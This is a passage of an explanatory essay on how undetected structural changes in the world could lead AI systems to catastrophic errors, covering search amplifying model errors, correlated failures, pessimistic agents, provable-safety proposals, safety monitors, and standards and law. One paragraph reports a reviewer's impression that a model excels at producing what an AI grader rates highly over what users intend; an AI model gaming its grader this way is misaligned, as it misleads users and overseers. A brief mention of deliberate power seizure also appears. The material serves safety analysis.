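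In Ray's data, 20 recorded outcomes would usually be enough to reveal the new variable or the interaction, although 2,000 records of the inputs contain no evidence of either. If the hospital in the earlier examples had a model with Ray's equations, the model's average squared error over 20 records would normally be about 0.09, with a standard error of 0.03. The new variable would raise the expected error to 0.73, and the interaction would raise it to about 0.63.

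## How an undetected violation could lead to catastrophe

If a hospital doses patients by an outdated rule for a week, it will harm some of them and then probably correct the mistake. A catastrophe, here meaning severe and widespread harm that nobody can reverse, takes more than one wrong rule. The argument that an undetected violation could cause one has six steps:

1. Capable AI systems choose their actions using learned models of the world.
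2. A structural violation can make such a model wrong where it is confident.
3. Detectors can fail to raise an alarm.
4. A system that searches for the best action tends to choose actions that its model overrates.
5. Many copies of the system can make the same mistake at once.
6. Some harms are permanent, so people cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

The argument applies even to a system with exactly the goals its builders intended, because such a system can still be wrong about what its actions will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises more familiar arguments, in which people specify a system's goals badly or the system learns different goals from the specified ones.

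The six steps make a catastrophe possible, but not likely. If each step had an 80% chance of holding for a particular system, given that the earlier steps held, the chance that all six held would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

### Do capable systems rely on learned models?

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must in effect have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a large range of interventions on that environment. This holds even for systems that have no explicit world model and only learn which action to take in which situation. The causal model can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions alone, and it is more accurate the closer those decisions are to optimal.

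A simple example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will improve. We tell it that somebody will cure the patient outright with probability q, and will otherwise give the patient a low dose of a drug. If p is the probability of improvement on that dose, an optimal agent bets on improvement when

q + (1 − q)p > 0.5

If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.375, then p must be (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2, so we learn what the agent in effect believes about the drug without asking it. With enough such mixtures, Richens and Everitt can recover the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's reward, except in a few finely balanced cases.

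The theorem does not cover agents whose decisions change the environment, which rules out most robots, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such agents. It also does not apply when a new variable appears, and it requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every relevant variable. A system can be very capable in familiar conditions without being that robust, and it may then rely on correlations that fail when conditions change.

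The theorem is also partly reassuring, because an agent robust enough to satisfy its conditions has an accurate causal model and should therefore cope with many of the violations in this argument. A system is more dangerous if it performs well enough for people to trust it but has never faced the change that its model gets wrong.

### Violations that the system itself causes

The earlier sections support the next two steps, since a model stays as confident as before when a drug's effect reverses, and standard detectors mostly measure something other than such changes. Dalrymple and colleagues add that deploying an AI system can itself cause the violation. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a good safety record from the first year may not apply to the second. They argue that developers of powerful AI should assume that conditions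 will shift.

Even if no detector raises an alarm, a person may notice the problem, such as a doctor who sees that patients are getting worse. A violation is more likely to go unnoticed when nobody checks the outcomes or when they take years to appear.

### Why searching for the best action makes errors worse

Suppose the drug's effect reverses, so that the response to dose x averages −0.6x instead of 0.6x. If doctors keep prescribing as before, the average response stays at 0, because patients on low doses gain as much as patients on high doses lose. Now suppose an AI system uses the old model to choose the best dose between −2 and 2. It gives everyone a dose of 2 and predicts an average response of 1.2, but the actual average is −1.2. The same model error does more harm in the second case because the system picks the dose with the highest predicted response, which is also the dose whose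 response the model overestimates most.

A more thorough search can make this worse. Suppose that good plans are worth at most 10 and the model values them correctly, but it rates one plan in 1,000 at 12 when that plan is really worth −100. Somebody who picked plans at random would choose a bad one once in 1,000 times. A system that picks the highest-rated plan will choose a bad one whenever its search includes one:

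| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a bad plan |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A more capable system may also have a better model. If the model overrated only one plan in 100,000, a search through 1,000 plans would lead to a bad one about 1% of the time. Greater capability therefore increases the danger only if the number of plans searched grows faster than the model's errors become rarer.

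The errors that matter put a harmful plan at the top of the ranking of plans. Many other errors do no harm. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. If it underrates a good plan, the system misses an opportunity.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that training a system against anticipated risks can make it more fragile to unanticipated ones. Training rewards the system for treating its builders' simplifying assumptions as true, so it can exploit them in ways that fail when the assumptions no longer hold.

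There are already signs of a similar problem when a learned model of what people want is flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, not the result of a controlled test.

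### Shared errors and backups

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems to choose doses, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems will fail that year, and the chance of more than 30 failing is below one in a million. If all the hospitals use the same model and a violation would make every system fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but a nationwide disaster is far more likely with the shared model.

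Lehman and colleagues give the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 as a real example. It happened partly because people wrongly assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and then optimised under that assumption as though they had contained the risk.

A violation may affect one hospital's copy of the model long before the others, because hospitals differ in their patients and procedures. The first failure can then serve as a warning, and a single update can repair every copy. But this works only if the hospitals share their results and the repair spreads faster than the violation.

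Important systems have backups, but a backup helps much less if it shares an assumption with the component it backs up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail one time in n and their failures are independent, both will fail together only one time in n². Two components that each fail once in 1,000 cases would then fail together once in a million. But if one case in 10,000 violates an assumption that both components need in order to work, they will fail together at least once in 10,000 cases, which is at least 100 times as often.

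Two neural networks trained on the same records are therefore poor backups for each other. A mechanical limit on the dose is a better backup because it works regardless of what the records left out. But even a good backup helps only if it is switched on, and in the Tempe crash the car's own emergency braking was switched off.

### When feedback comes too late

Feedback is a strong defence against overrated actions, because a system tends to take the actions it overrates, and the results provide evidence of the mistake. The system may never correct its estimate of an underrated action, because nobody tries it. In the earlier example, a hospital needed about 50 responses to detect a reversed drug effect. If 1,000 hospitals shared their records, they could collect those responses in a day, whereas if each had to detect the reversal for itself, together they would treat about 50,000 patients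 by the wrong rule.

Feedback does not help if the first mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent faces two identical buttons. One gives a reward every day, and the other ends all rewards forever. If the agent has no information about which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) notes that such traps make it impossible to guarantee a limit on an agent's losses in every possible environment.

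Few decisions resemble the two buttons, because most systems give some warning and society can recover from most individual mistakes, even fatal ones. The argument applies mainly to actions with widespread, irreversible effects, such as releasing a self-spreading organism or starting a war. It also applies to delayed harms. If a drug causes organ damage only after ten years, millions of people could take it before the first case appears.

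### Can recent models work out the new rules?

The strongest recent evidence against the argument comes from testing AI systems on unfamiliar rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. People can solve all the games, but leading AI models scored under 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

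ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize as reporting that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% on the standard setup in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists best scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

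GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. With the more helpful setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In one maze game, where it could write and run programs, it started with a pathfinding program. When it noticed that its model lacked combat and moving patrols, it added rules for them, and it wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Many of the agents in earlier sections could add missing factors only with help from an expert.

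These results show that learned systems can sometimes cope with new rules, but they are less reassuring about violations that nobody notices. In the games, a system can safely learn by trial and error because the worst result of a mistake is a lower score. A hospital can't try random doses to learn the rules, and nobody can safely test whether an action would cause a catastrophe.

The games also make new rules easier to discover. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic, so one surprising move can prove that a rule is wrong, whereas a surprising patient in the dose example is very weak evidence against the dosing rule. The player also has a reason to explore, because they know from the start that the rules are unfamiliar. A system that has used the same dosing rule successfully for years has no such reason when the correct rule changes.

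A model with this ability would still be useful in a hospital, where it could suggest missing variables, design a small trial, or compare new records with known drug interactions. It would reduce the danger most where someone regularly asks it to look for violations and lets it run safe experiments.

### Assuming the worst

Builders can make a system cautious about actions whose effects it might have misjudged, instead of trying to detect every violation. Cohen and Hutter design an agent that keeps a list of possible world models, each with a probability. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then calculates each plan's expected reward under each selected model and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest.

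For example, suppose a hospital considers three models of a drug:

| Model | Probability | Value of a high dose | Value of a low dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works as usual | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weaker than usual | 20% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Toxic at high doses | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |

The high dose has the better average value, 0.77 against 0.57. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and still chooses the high dose. If β is 0.95, it also considers the toxic model and chooses the low dose.

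Such an agent would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human expert. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and hands over decisions less and less often.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Consider a world model that matches the true world until a certain event occurs, and then predicts no reward for ever. As long as the event has not occurred, no evidence can count against this model relative to the truth, because both make the same predictions. If the agent keeps it on the list, it will avoid causing the event or leave the decision to its mentor. If w is the model's initial probability, the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

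1 − (1 − β)/w

The builders do not have to describe the event or even think of it. But the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the evidence eliminates wrong models and w rises. This can raise w only so far, because the evidence cannot change the ratio between w and the probability of the true model.

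The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, such as curing a disease for the first time. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism in an earlier method did more harm than good. Their own agent's caution can be adjusted, but nobody knows in advance which setting will rule out the catastrophes without also ruling out most useful actions.

Another condition is that the true world is among the agent's possible models. Cohen and Hutter can satisfy this by including every world that a computer program could simulate, but no real computer could run the resulting agent. A practical version would need to consider fewer models, and if there is a structural violation, the true world may not be among them.

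### Proofs about a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers prove a system safe before using it. Their approach uses a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory reduced the rate to below 0.4%.

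An obvious criticism is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps and 37% for a million steps. Estimating ε is hard because it has to include the chance of an unknown unknown. Setting that chance is the same problem as choosing a probability for "something else" on a list of explanations.

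They also reply that if a system could carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable answer to fears about a system that deliberately seizes power. It is less convincing for accidents, because a system can cause great harm with a model that is accurate enough to act on but wrong about side effects.

The best reply from proponents of world models is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A pharmacist who reads the assumptions may notice that the second medicine is missing. But Lehman and colleagues warn that formal models of risk can give people a false sense of security, and a mathematical proof may be especially likely to do so.

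The approach works best when the proof needs few assumptions. For example, a proof that a pump's software never requests more than a certain dose holds for every patient, but a proof that the patient's glucose will stay in a safe range also depends on how the patient's body works. For people and other systems that are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. A wider set leaves less room for surprises but makes the proof harder and may rule out useful actions.

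### Monitoring safety directly

*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) criticises systems that stop making decisions whenever their inputs look unusual. Such systems can raise false alarms, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance when a car has no human driver to take over.

One recommendation is to monitor the safety requirement directly. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and the monitor predicts that it will come no closer than 5 metres, a margin of 3 metres. If recent predictions have been wrong by as much as 4 metres, the true margin could be −1 metre, so the monitor raises an alarm. It adjusts the allowance for error as new results arrive, which provides a guarantee under any shift in the data. In simulations of self-driving cars, the monitor caught most violations in good time after such shifts.

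The guarantee limits how often the range will be wrong over a long period, but the range can still be wrong the first time something changes. If that first error causes a catastrophe, adjusting the range afterward can't prevent it. The monitor also checks only the requirements on its list, so it would miss any kind of harm they don't cover.

Lin and Lee's method for the "recover" part transforms unusual inputs to make them more like the training data, for example by removing noise from an image. This restored some of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost. It would not help with a changed mechanism, because making a patient's record resemble the training data doesn't restore the drug's old effect.

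### Learning from evolution

Lehman and colleagues look for a remedy in biological evolution. In the 1980s, ships carried zebra mussels in their ballast tanks from Europe to the North American Great Lakes, where the mussels thrived although their ancestors had never lived in such an environment. Evolution works without foresight, but it produced many different ways of living, and the ones that survived repeated unexpected changes tended to be robust.

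Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "diversify-and-filter". A developer could maintain many different systems, keep exposing them to new problems, and discard those that fail. They contrast this with the usual practice in machine learning, where builders collect the problems they can anticipate and train a single system to solve them.

Using a variety of systems would help prevent them all from making the same mistake, provided that their assumptions differ. Filtering out the systems that fail is harder to justify, because evolution does this through death and extinction, which is unacceptable in a hospital. Failures in a simulation are harmless, but the people who build it may omit the same factors that the systems omit. Surviving past surprises is also only weak evidence that a system will survive a new kind.

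Lehman and colleagues doubted that current methods, which ignore unknown unknowns, would produce robustness to them as a by-product. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat weakens this criticism, because recent models learned new games without any obvious imitation of evolution. But those games are a much narrower challenge than the open world that Lehman and colleagues have in mind.

### Standards and the law

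Hodge and colleagues write that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, applies only within an "operational design domain", such as certain roads and weather. Its guarantees no longer hold outside that domain, so the system must recognise when it has left. A structural violation may go unnoticed because it can happen inside the domain. For example, other drivers may start to behave differently while a car is still on an approved road in approved weather.

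ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the standard, developers can reduce unknown hazards but not eliminate them, so they must keep watching for new ones once the vehicles are on the road.

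Testing alone is a slow way to reduce unknown unknowns. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The car would have to drive about three million miles without failing to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per million miles. Even then, the result would apply only while traffic stayed similar to the traffic in the test.

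The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower formula, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. This duty excludes possibilities that nobody could reasonably have thought of, but it includes risks that a provider should have foreseen and didn't. For example, a provider could hardly call an interaction between two medicines unforeseeable if any pharmacist could have told the provider about it.

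The Act also requires providers to collect data after a system goes on the market and to evaluate other risks that the data reveal. This is the part of the law best suited to unknown unknowns, but it works only if the first harms are small enough to learn from.
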